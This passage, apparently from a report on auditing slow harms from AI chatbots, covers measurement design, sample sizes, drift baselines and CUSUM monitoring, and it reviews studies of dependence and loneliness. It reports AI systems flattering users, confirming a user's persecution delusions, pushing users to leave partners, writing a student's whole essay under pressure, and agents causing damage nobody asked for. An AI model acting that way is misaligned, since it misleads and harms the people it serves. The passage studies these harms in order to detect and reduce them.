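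Slow harm has also led to quick demands for information, but usually after somebody could name a victim. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Sixteen days later the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Reporters had also just exposed Meta's lax rules for its chatbots, so the lawsuit was not the only reason. But the Commission's questions were about whole populations of users and would have been just as sensible a year earlier.

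### The case for putting catastrophes first

A developer could reply that testing whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might escape its developer's control, should come before testing for flattery. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its most important safety tests, as its approach to "the most serious risks". Under the version it adopted in April 2025, a risk should meet five conditions before the company tracks it this way: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

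In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and planned to deal with them through its rules for users and by watching for misuse after release. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o less than two weeks later.

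There is a good argument for this order of priorities. Testing before release is most valuable for harms that are fast and permanent, such as the spread of a pathogen. Slower harms leave time to observe and correct them, as when OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model within days. The arithmetic can also favour testing for rare disasters. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, and a test that catches half of such models saves 50 lives per release on average. Events have also strengthened the argument. GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that agents can do real damage that nobody asked for.

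But this ranking is fragile because it depends on the assumed probability of the attack. If the chance is one in 10 million, the expected toll falls to a tenth of a death, and nobody can currently distinguish that probability from the earlier one with any confidence. A developer that still puts catastrophes first because it gives extra weight to enormous losses should state that reason.

OpenAI's five conditions also select harms by more than their severity. Fine-particle pollution causes a very large number of deaths, but it works over decades and regulators can reduce it, so an air quality agency that used these conditions might have left it off the list. The "measurable" condition is even more of a problem. A company reasonably wants tests that work, but a harm can fail this condition simply because nobody has paid for the research, and the company then has no measurement to show whether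 the harm is severe.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and EU requirements, notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A company can therefore be required to assess manipulation for European regulators while leaving it out of its own most important tests. The two practices are compatible, but a reviewer should check which document controls the decision to release.

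A reviewer can also ask for evidence that the ranking was deliberate. A developer that weighed gradual harms and ranked them lower should have a record of which ones it considered, roughly how large it thought they were, and why it left them until after release. It should also be able to say who is watching for them now and what result would make it withdraw a model. If it has no such record, it may have neglected those harms for the same reasons as OSHA or Facebook, and its priorities might be right only by luck.

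## Stating a gradual AI harm so that it can be measured

Many people worry that users are coming to rely on chatbots too much. An auditor can't test that worry as it stands, because it doesn't specify which users, what they rely on chatbots for, or how much is too much. Auditors who decide these things only after seeing the data can reach opposite conclusions about the same product, each with supporting figures.

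Something similar happened with COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe how the news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in each racial group. Both can be true. Suppose that 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend and 20% of people labelled low-risk do, whichever of two groups they belong to. With 1,000 people in each group:

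| | Reoffend | Don't reoffend | Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 500 | 300 (60%) |
| Group B | 300 | 700 | 100 (14%) |

The label means the same thing in both groups, but among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely as those in the other group to get the wrong label. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what counts as unfair.

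### Turning a worry into a claim

A testable claim about a gradual harm specifies:

- who is exposed
- which behaviour of the AI system they meet
- over what period
- which outcome changes, and in which direction
- compared with what

One such claim about reliance on chatbots would be that, among students aged 14 to 16 who use a chatbot for maths homework at least three times a week, those given finished solutions will solve fewer problems unaided at the end of a term than similar students given only hints. This replaces the phrase "too much" with a loss that somebody can measure. If both groups solve the same number of problems, this version of the worry is wrong, though another version might still be right.

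The comparison is the easiest part to leave out, but it determines how the answer can be used. Comparing these students with classmates who use no chatbot would help a school decide whether to allow the product, while comparing the effects of finished solutions and hints would help the developer decide what to change.

### Reply, conversation, person or population

An auditor also has to choose the unit to score. Most safety tests score single replies. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, give two reasons why this misses gradual harm. *Compositional* harm comes from repeating replies that are each acceptable, as when a chatbot praises every plan a user proposes. *Emergent* harm appears only after several exchanges. They cite evidence that chatbots express emotions or claim a relationship with the user disproportionately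 often in later replies.

| Unit | Suits | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | Slurs, dangerous instructions, factual errors | Harm from a series of acceptable replies |
| Conversation | Flattery or false beliefs that build up over an hour | What the person did next, and how often they came back |
| User over months | Dependence, lost skills, changed beliefs | Effects on people who don't use the product |
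| Population | Shifts in voting, loneliness or exam results | Which people were harmed, and by which product |

A sensible rule is to use the smallest unit in which the harm could show up. For dangerous instructions that is the reply, and for the homework claim it is the student. A larger unit can be worse because following people for months costs more, intrudes further on their privacy, and gives other changes in their lives time to affect the result.

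### What an analysis of 1.5 million conversations measured

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, started from a similarly vague worry, that AI assistants weaken people's control over their own lives. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they could analyse conversations with Claude that outsiders can't see. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs, value judgements or actions have gone wrong in a particular way. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest:

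- In *reality distortion*, the person comes to believe something false, perhaps that the forest is only degraded scrubland.
- In *value judgement distortion*, the person adopts a judgement that isn't really their own, perhaps that economic needs should override protecting nature.
- In *action distortion*, the person does something that doesn't reflect their values, perhaps submitting a public comment that the assistant wrote and that misstates their position.

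Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as harm under this definition. Someone who relies on satellite navigation may never learn to steer by the stars, but can still know where they are and go where they want. The definition therefore separates harmful reliance from convenience, a distinction missing from the original worry.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A rate of this potential counts risky situations, whether or not anyone was harmed. They compare such a situation to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescription and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The potential is always there, but it does harm only if the doctor acts against what the patient would consider their own interests.

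The study used a random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A larger Claude model then rated each from "none" to "severe" for the three distortions. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

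| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any distortion, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

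In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude might tell a user that an elaborate story of surveillance and persecution was "CONFIRMED". Severe vulnerability, by contrast, describes the user's state, and Claude may have responded well to it.

The overall rate depends heavily on what people use Claude for. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, so if programmers used Claude twice as much, the overall rate would fall even if Claude's relationship advice stayed the same. A specification should therefore name the subject of the conversations as well as the product.

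It is also hard to tell from the rate how many people are at risk. Suppose every user has 500 conversations a year. At 0.076%, the average user would have 0.38 conversations a year with severe potential for reality distortion. If these were scattered at random, nearly a third of users would have at least one. If they all came from people who had one every week, only 0.7% of users would have any, but each would have 52. The first pattern would call for a general change to the model, and the second for finding and helping a small group. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these patterns apart, because privacy restrictions limited them to analysing one conversation at a time.

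### Why approval ratings would mislead an auditor

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using about 560,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

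The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it happened gradually over several months, with no jump when they came out. Part of it came from an increase in conversations about personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, and the mix of people who give ratings may have changed. If 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 are complaints about broken code, and better models cut the complaints to 200, the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7% even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same. The rise is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that Claude became more harmful.

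Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This pattern held across subjects, so it can't be due only to people rating relationship advice more generously than computer code.

In conversations with signs of actual harm, users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret gave ratings well below average. People mark a conversation down when they realise it has hurt them, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy against them may be grateful for the help. One group of summaries included users who told Claude "you've opened my eyes".

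User satisfaction is a reasonable measure of harms that users notice, such as wrong directions, but it can give the wrong result when a harm works by changing what users believe. An auditor who compared two versions of Claude by their approval ratings could therefore recommend the one that misled more people. Users in OpenAI's trial similarly favoured a flattering version of GPT-4o.

Training a model on people's approval need not go quite so badly. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers scored highest by a *preference model*, which developers use in training to predict the answers people would prefer. This one was also meant to favor honest and harmless answers. The selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. Ordinary training may not create the problem, but this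 test gives no reason to expect training to remove it.

### What a single transcript leaves out

The figures for actual harm depend on users mentioning it in the same conversation. Some users returned to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But if someone sends such a message, loses a friend and never tells Claude, the figures don't include that harm. Sharma and colleagues found no cases of actual value judgement distortion, but they rightly don't conclude that there were none.

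A transcript also contains only the user's side of the story. In some conversations Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "abusive" and told the user to leave. Leaving may have been the right decision if the partner was violent, and a serious mistake if the user was describing one bad week. The transcript could be identical in both cases, so reading it more carefully won't help. It also can't show what the user would have done without Claude, or after asking a friend who was just as quick to take sides.

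Someone therefore has to follow up with users. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, analysis of several conversations by the same person, and randomised trials.

### Measuring the person, asking for reports, or simulating the user

Ibrahim and colleagues would build follow-up with users into the evaluation. An auditor first describes how a property of the model might lead to a behavior, and how that behavior might change the user. The auditor then measures the user as well as the model. A test can detect manipulative language in a reply, but only the user's later decision shows whether it worked. Possible measures include questionnaires on regret, how often people revise the assistant's drafts, and whether they follow its suggestions afterwards.

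Ibrahim and colleagues consider evidence from real chat logs, experiments with volunteers, and simulated users. Logs are realistic but can't easily establish causes, while experiments can but are expensive and somewhat artificial. Simulation allows tests that would be unethical with real people in distress, though simulated people can be caricatures, especially of marginalised groups. The paper is a proposal and reports no results, but it addresses the outcome and the comparison, the two parts of a claim that are hardest to get from transcripts.

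Another approach lets users say what harmed them. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that this matters most when a system adapts to each person. Auditors usually test a system with no memory of the user and define harm once, for whole demographic groups. But two people from the same group can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is offensive, and one person can change their mind. Someone might enjoy food recommendations based on their culture and later find them stereotyped.

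Cha proposes that users should be able to mark a harmful moment during a conversation, explain it if they wish, and adopt or reject descriptions that other users have written. Cha also warns that the people whom the system's defaults suit worst would do most of the unpaid reporting, and might have to reveal more about themselves to get better treatment.

This argument has not been tested in a trial either, and it deliberately covers only harms that users recognise. Like other complaint-driven oversight, it would miss the user who thanked Claude for opening their eyes, because that user would see nothing to report. But user reports would be very useful before an audit, because they could reveal outcomes that no auditor had thought to measure.

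Vadlamani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there were no good benchmarks for auditing how people interact with AI. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), is the most ambitious attempt to supply one. It combines 809 criteria from 26 sources. Some describe behaviour a model should show, such as encouraging users to reflect, and others behaviour it should avoid, such as claiming to understand the user better than their family does. For each criterion, one AI model plays a teenager or an adult in conversations of up to six turns, and another judges whether the behaviour occurred.

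Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of tests. In one conversation, a simulated student short of time asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay, "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations, following one rule of academic honesty even though it had done the student's thinking.

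ImpactBench's failure rate of nearly half and the 0.076% in real Claude conversations measure different things. ImpactBench instructs its simulated users to provoke a failure and keep trying, and reviewers judged that they applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of sampled conversations. Like a crash test, this is useful, but it doesn't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also warn that they measured models' behaviour, not its effects on people.

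ImpactBench is especially useful because a developer can test every new version on the same scenarios before releasing it. Its ranking of models calls for more caution because the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. Luna finished second on both kinds of criteria, just behind another model from the same family. That result may be accurate, but researchers should check it using a judge from a different company.

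### How a specification goes wrong

A common mistake is to measure whatever is easiest to count. A company might track dependence by minutes of use, which would give the same score to somebody practising Spanish and somebody asking whether to shower or eat first. The mistake becomes apparent when the score changes without any change in people's lives. An auditor can test for this by adding "but it's your decision" to every reply. If the score improves while users follow the advice just as often, the score measures politeness. Sharma and colleagues noticed that the model grading their artificial prompts sometimes judged identical advice differently because only one reply contained such a phrase. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest establishing in experiments with people that a behaviour affects them before using it as a quick test.

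Another mistake is to trust an automatic classifier that nobody has properly compared with human judgement. Sharma and colleagues compared theirs with only one person's ratings of 50 conversations. It matched that person's ratings exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

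Classifier errors distort the measured rate more when the harm is rare. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated one conversation in 3,000 as severe, 500 of those 1,140 would be false alarms, and a check of 50 conversations would be very unlikely to reveal the problem. At least two people should separately read a random sample of the conversations the classifier flagged, to count false alarms, and a random sample of the rest, to count misses.

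ImpactBench's judge matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases. But on the four criteria where several experts rated the same conversations, two experts agreed with each other only 44–73% of the time, depending on the criterion. When experts disagree that often, the definition is probably at fault, and a better classifier won't fix it. Identical scores for every model can also mean that the criteria are flawed. On one set of seven criteria about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every test, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that the criteria need checking before anyone blames the models.

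A definition that assumes its own conclusion is the hardest mistake to spot. In one of Sharma and colleagues' artificial prompts, a parent asks whether to give in to a three-year-old's tantrum about the television. Two replies both say to hold firm and suggest nearly the same words. The grader classed one as supporting disempowerment because it gave orders, and the other as avoiding it because it added that the parent knew the child best. If direct advice is disempowering by definition, a finding that direct assistants are more disempowering only restates the definition.

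Overlapping definitions can also make a correlation inevitable. Sharma and colleagues report that dependent users had more potential for distortion, and treat this as support for using dependence as a warning sign. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, and both definitions mention users who hand over many of their problems or decisions to the AI, so some correlation was inevitable. Having users fill in a separate questionnaire about dependence would be a fairer test. An auditor can catch most circular definitions by trying to write down, before collecting data, a realistic result that would show no harm. If nobody can think of one, the definition needs rewriting.

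### A specification for one harm

The specification below concerns people who let an assistant conduct their relationships for them. The outcome is regret, because users sometimes regretted sending messages that Claude had written, and because it lets the people concerned judge for themselves what went wrong. The main measure is the Decision Regret Scale, a short questionnaire developed for medical decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues list it as a possible measure.

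Both groups in the comparison get help with their messages, so the result would concern how the assistant helps, not whether people should use one. The questionnaire covers each person's most important relationship decision, whether or not they consulted the assistant about it, because otherwise a version that people consulted only about their worst problems would look more harmful than it was. The five-point threshold is a judgement that the auditor should make before seeing any results.

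| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | People regret their relationship decisions more when an assistant writes messages and makes choices for them on request than when it first asks what they want |
| Who is exposed | Consenting adults who asked the assistant about a personal relationship in at least four of the past eight weeks |
| Behaviour | The assistant writes a complete message, or tells the user what to decide, without asking what the user wants to achieve |
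| Period | 12 weeks of ordinary use |
| Unit | The user |
| Outcome | Average score on the Decision Regret Scale, from 0 to 100, for the user's most important relationship decision in each fortnight, two weeks after making it |
| Comparison | Similar users, chosen at random, whose assistant asks what they want and then helps them write or decide |
| Smallest difference that matters | 5 points |
| Result that would count against the claim | A difference clearly below 5 points, or less regret among users whose assistant doesn't ask |
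| Check on the behaviour | Two people who don't know which group a user is in separately read 400 random conversations and record whether the assistant asked first |
| Not to be used as evidence of safety | Thumbs-up ratings, time spent with the assistant, or the number of reminders that the choice is the user's |
| What it will miss | False beliefs that users never come to regret, harm to the people who receive the messages, and effects that take longer than 12 weeks |

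## Detecting small effects and slow change in an AI system

The specification for relationship advice sets 5 points on the regret scale as the smallest difference that matters. Whether a study can detect that difference depends mainly on how many people take part. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), about 250 people in each group would be enough. Detecting a 1-point difference would require about 6,300 in each group. Gradual harms often have small effects per person, so an auditor should do this calculation before collecting data.

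### How many people a test needs

An auditor who compares two versions of an assistant can report a change that was only chance, or miss a real one. By convention, researchers limit the first risk to 5% (the *significance level*) and the second to 20%. A test then has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size, which is called its *power*. If *p*₁ is the old rate of harm and *p*₂ the new rate that the auditor wants to be able to detect, each group needs about

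*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. The 7.85 comes from the two conventions and would be larger for a stricter test. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the part in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295. Dividing by 0.01² gives 295, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,300. The last two rows below start from the 0.076% of Claude conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion.

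| Old rate | New rate | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.076% | 0.152% | 31,000 |
| 0.076% | 0.084% | about 2 million |

Pre-release tests are usually far too small to detect small differences between versions. A developer that tries 500 prompts on each version has only about a one in four chance of noticing that a failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. The new rate would have to be about 3.7% for the developer to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase. Even if 300 prompts produce no failures, the true rate could be as high as 1%, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts.

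Evaluators can get round this by using prompts that provoke failures, as ImpactBench does. If those prompts raised both rates twentyfold, to 20% and 40%, about 80 conversations with each version would be enough. But the test would show only how the two versions behave on those prompts. Evaluators can detect small changes in ordinary use only after release, when there are millions of conversations to sample.

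The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested two small open models with 180 prompts, consisting of 30 questions about self-interest, each worded in six ways. A model that fails one wording of a question will probably fail the others. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the 180 answers would provide only about as much evidence as 51 independent ones. Kaplan therefore treats each question, rather than each prompt, as the unit of analysis. Several conversations with the same user likewise need to be treated as one unit.

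Kaplan's other precautions take few resources, and any auditor could copy them. One is to compare two samples from the same unchanged model. If they differ, the method is picking up noise. Another is to train a model on a known amount of harmful material and check that the test detects it. An auditor who finds no change should also state how large a change the test could have missed.

### Comparing every release with a fixed baseline

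*Drift* is slow change in a system's behaviour or effects, across versions or over continued use. A series of tests can miss it even when each test works as intended. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of a set of safety questions well, and its developer approves any update that scores no more than 1 point below the previous version. Twelve updates that each lose 1 point will all pass, and the assistant will end up at 78%.

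The remedy is a *fixed baseline*, an unchanging reference point against which the developer compares every later version. Here it would be the original 90%:

| Update | Score | Loss since previous version | Loss since baseline | Questions per version needed to detect the loss since baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 point | 1 point | 14,700 |
| 3 | 87% | 1 point | 3 points | 1,800 |
| 6 | 84% | 1 point | 6 points | 490 |
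| 12 | 78% | 1 point | 12 points | 140 |

A developer that compares each version only with the one before it would need at least 14,700 questions in each comparison to detect the decline. If it compares each version with a fixed baseline instead, even a modest test will eventually detect the decline, because the loss accumulates across versions without a matching increase in noise.

Medical statisticians call this problem *bio-creep*. A new drug can be approved if it is not much worse than an existing one, so after several rounds the latest drug may be much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for updates to medical AI. Bio-creep was common under simple policies, such as comparing each update with the current version or with the first approved version.

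A fixed baseline is therefore not enough. If an early update raised the score from 90% to 95%, a later one could give up the whole gain and still match the baseline. It makes sense to compare each update with the best version so far as well as the first. Errors also accumulate. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits 20 of them can expect one to get through. Feng and colleagues designed policies that limit such errors over the whole series of updates. In the simulations, these policies controlled bio-creep while approving most of the good updates. That result assumes that patients stay much the same over time. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the guarantee fails if the data change.

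A fair comparison requires the same questions, grader and settings for both versions. The grader can be imperfect, because biases that affect both versions equally mostly cancel out. But a developer that switches to a newer grading model halfway through can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the assistant or the grader.

Whether a model reasons before answering can affect whether an audit detects harmful drift. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an auditor should test both settings. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, so the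 experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

Test questions become less reliable over time, since they can leak into training data. An auditor can keep some of them secret, and run the old and new sets side by side before replacing any. Records of real use are harder to compare over time because the users change as well as the system. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate once deployed agents learn or face inputs that adapt to them. An auditor can partly correct for changes in users by weighting each month's conversations to the same mix of subjects, so that an influx of programmers isn't mistaken for an improvement in relationship advice.

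### CUSUM charts for slow change after release

After release, an auditor might take a weekly reading, such as the share of sampled conversations in which the assistant discourages someone from talking to friends. A Shewhart control chart raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the normal average. It catches sudden jumps but misses a long run of slightly high readings.

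A *cumulative-sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from successive readings. The auditor first converts each reading to *y*, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the normal average, then updates a running total *C*:

*C*(this week) = max[0, *C*(last week) + *y* − *k*]

The alarm sounds when *C* passes a threshold, *h*. Subtracting *k* each week pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed. Because the total never goes below zero, good results last year can't hide bad ones now. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects falls.

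Suppose the normal rate is 2.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the auditor chooses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5:

| Week | Rate | *y* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.1% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 2.3% | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2.4% | 2.0 | 5.5 (alarm) |

The ordinary chart would still be silent, because no week came near its limit of 2.6%. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, compares how many readings the two charts need on average before an alarm:

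| Shift in the average | Ordinary chart | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With weekly readings, a shift of half a standard deviation would take about three years to show up on the ordinary chart and about nine months on the CUSUM chart, which also gives fewer false alarms. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for large jumps, so both are worth running.

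Nine months is still a long time. The auditor can shorten it by setting *k* to half the shift that matters, here 0.25. According to an approximation in *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, a threshold of about 8.6 would then detect the shift in 31 weeks, with a false alarm about every 500 weeks. Reading more conversations helps much more. If most of the week-to-week variation comes from sampling, reading four times as many halves the standard deviation. The same change is then a full standard deviation, and the original chart detects it in 10 weeks.

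These averages assume that one week's reading doesn't help to predict the next. But exam seasons and holidays affect real use, so high readings tend to occur in consecutive weeks. In one of Bourazas's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings cuts the average time to a false alarm from 200 readings to 38. The usual solution is to predict each reading from earlier ones and chart only the prediction errors. Evaluators can learn from hospitals, since *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes CUSUM and other control charts as established ways to monitor medical data and the AI that uses it.

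### What to put on the chart

Even a well-made chart can miss a decline if it tracks the wrong measure. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models became less accurate as conversations went on, with much of the fall in the first 20 turns. Their replies remained coherent and grew more alike, so a monitor that looked for falling quality would have detected no problem. None of the early-warning methods in the study passed its tests. The early fall also came before a detector could have established a baseline, which is another reason to measure the baseline separately.

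Auditors also have to decide which measures to combine. For medical models, *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends pooling tasks that depend on the same capability, such as summarising different kinds of document. A few failures in each task may show no trend until they are combined. Kaplan had the opposite problem in a preliminary run, where an overall score for seven kinds of behaviour didn't move even though two of them had clearly shifted. Pooling makes a change easier to see when the measures move together, but hides it when only one or two move. An auditor should combine measures that are likely to share a cause and chart the rest separately.

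### Finding out whether the AI system caused the change

A CUSUM alarm shows that something changed, but the cause could be a new model, a new group of users or a bad winter. The most convincing way to find out is to use a *holdout group*, a random sample of users who keep the old version, or go without a new feature, for months after everyone else gets the change. Because the sample is random, a difference between these users and the rest that is too large to be luck should come from the product.

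Dropout can hide a harm even when there is a holdout group. Suppose a feature raises the number of very lonely users from 50 to 100 in every 1,000. Everyone in the holdout group answers the final survey, but half of the very lonely users with the feature have stopped replying. The measured rates are then 5.0% in the holdout group (50 of 1,000) and 5.3% in the feature group (50 of 950), a gap of about 0.3 percentage points when the true gap is 5. The auditor should compare dropout in the two groups and pay people enough to finish the survey even if they have left the product.

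*Contamination* occurs when people in the holdout group are exposed anyway, perhaps through a rival's chatbot or a friend's account. If a fifth of them get the full effect, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth and the study needs about 56% more people to detect it. A holdout also can't measure effects that spread beyond users, such as a change in how a whole school does its homework.

A *staggered roll-out* gives everyone the feature eventually, but on different dates. Suppose average loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rises from 2.20 to 2.30 in a region that gets the feature in November, and from 2.10 to 2.16 in a region that is still waiting. The rise in the second region suggests that winter accounts for 0.06 of the rise in the first, which leaves 0.04 for the feature. This works only if both regions would have changed by the same amount without the feature. Companies like to launch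 first where they expect success, so the order should be random. The comparison ends when the last region gets the feature, and a slow harm may not have appeared by then.

The third design is to *measure the same people repeatedly*. People differ from one another much more than they change in a few months, so this removes a lot of noise. If first and second scores correlate at 0.8, measuring 200 people twice estimates an average change as precisely as comparing two separate groups of 1,000 each. But if people choose how much to use the product, the design can't separate the effect of heavy use from the effect of whatever led them to use it heavily. It works best combined with a holdout.

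### What studies of chatbot users have found

Researchers have now used several of these designs on the question of whether chatbots make people lonelier.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early trial, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the study but socialised slightly less. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores.

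The finding about heavy users matters most for gradual harm, but it isn't experimental, because participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes could reflect the time of year. Even the randomised comparison between voice and text is less secure than it looks, because the researchers adjusted for daily use. The voice versions led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the treatment affects can distort the comparison.

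In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games without AI, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects people reported on their relationships. Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly for the better. But this perception wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference.

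Only 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games. A trial that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, nine times the average benefit of leaving Facebook in the studies described earlier. The trial is decent evidence that three weeks of Replika doesn't greatly change the average person's social life, but it could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter across millions of users.

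A trial from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford is the most informative about cause. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal workings to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one version every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychological or social health.

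The trial also shows why a short test can mislead. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. A developer that tested only first impressions would have overestimated how much people would like the warm version after a month, and would not have measured their growing attachment. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar delay in *How AI Companionship Develops*. They gave 110 users of AI companions a generic chatbot to talk to once a week, and people's views of it started to resemble their views of their own companions only in the third week.

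The evidence on effects over a year is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who used them more intensively at the follow-up had lower well-being, after allowing for their well-being a year earlier. These heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between intensive use and lower well-being.

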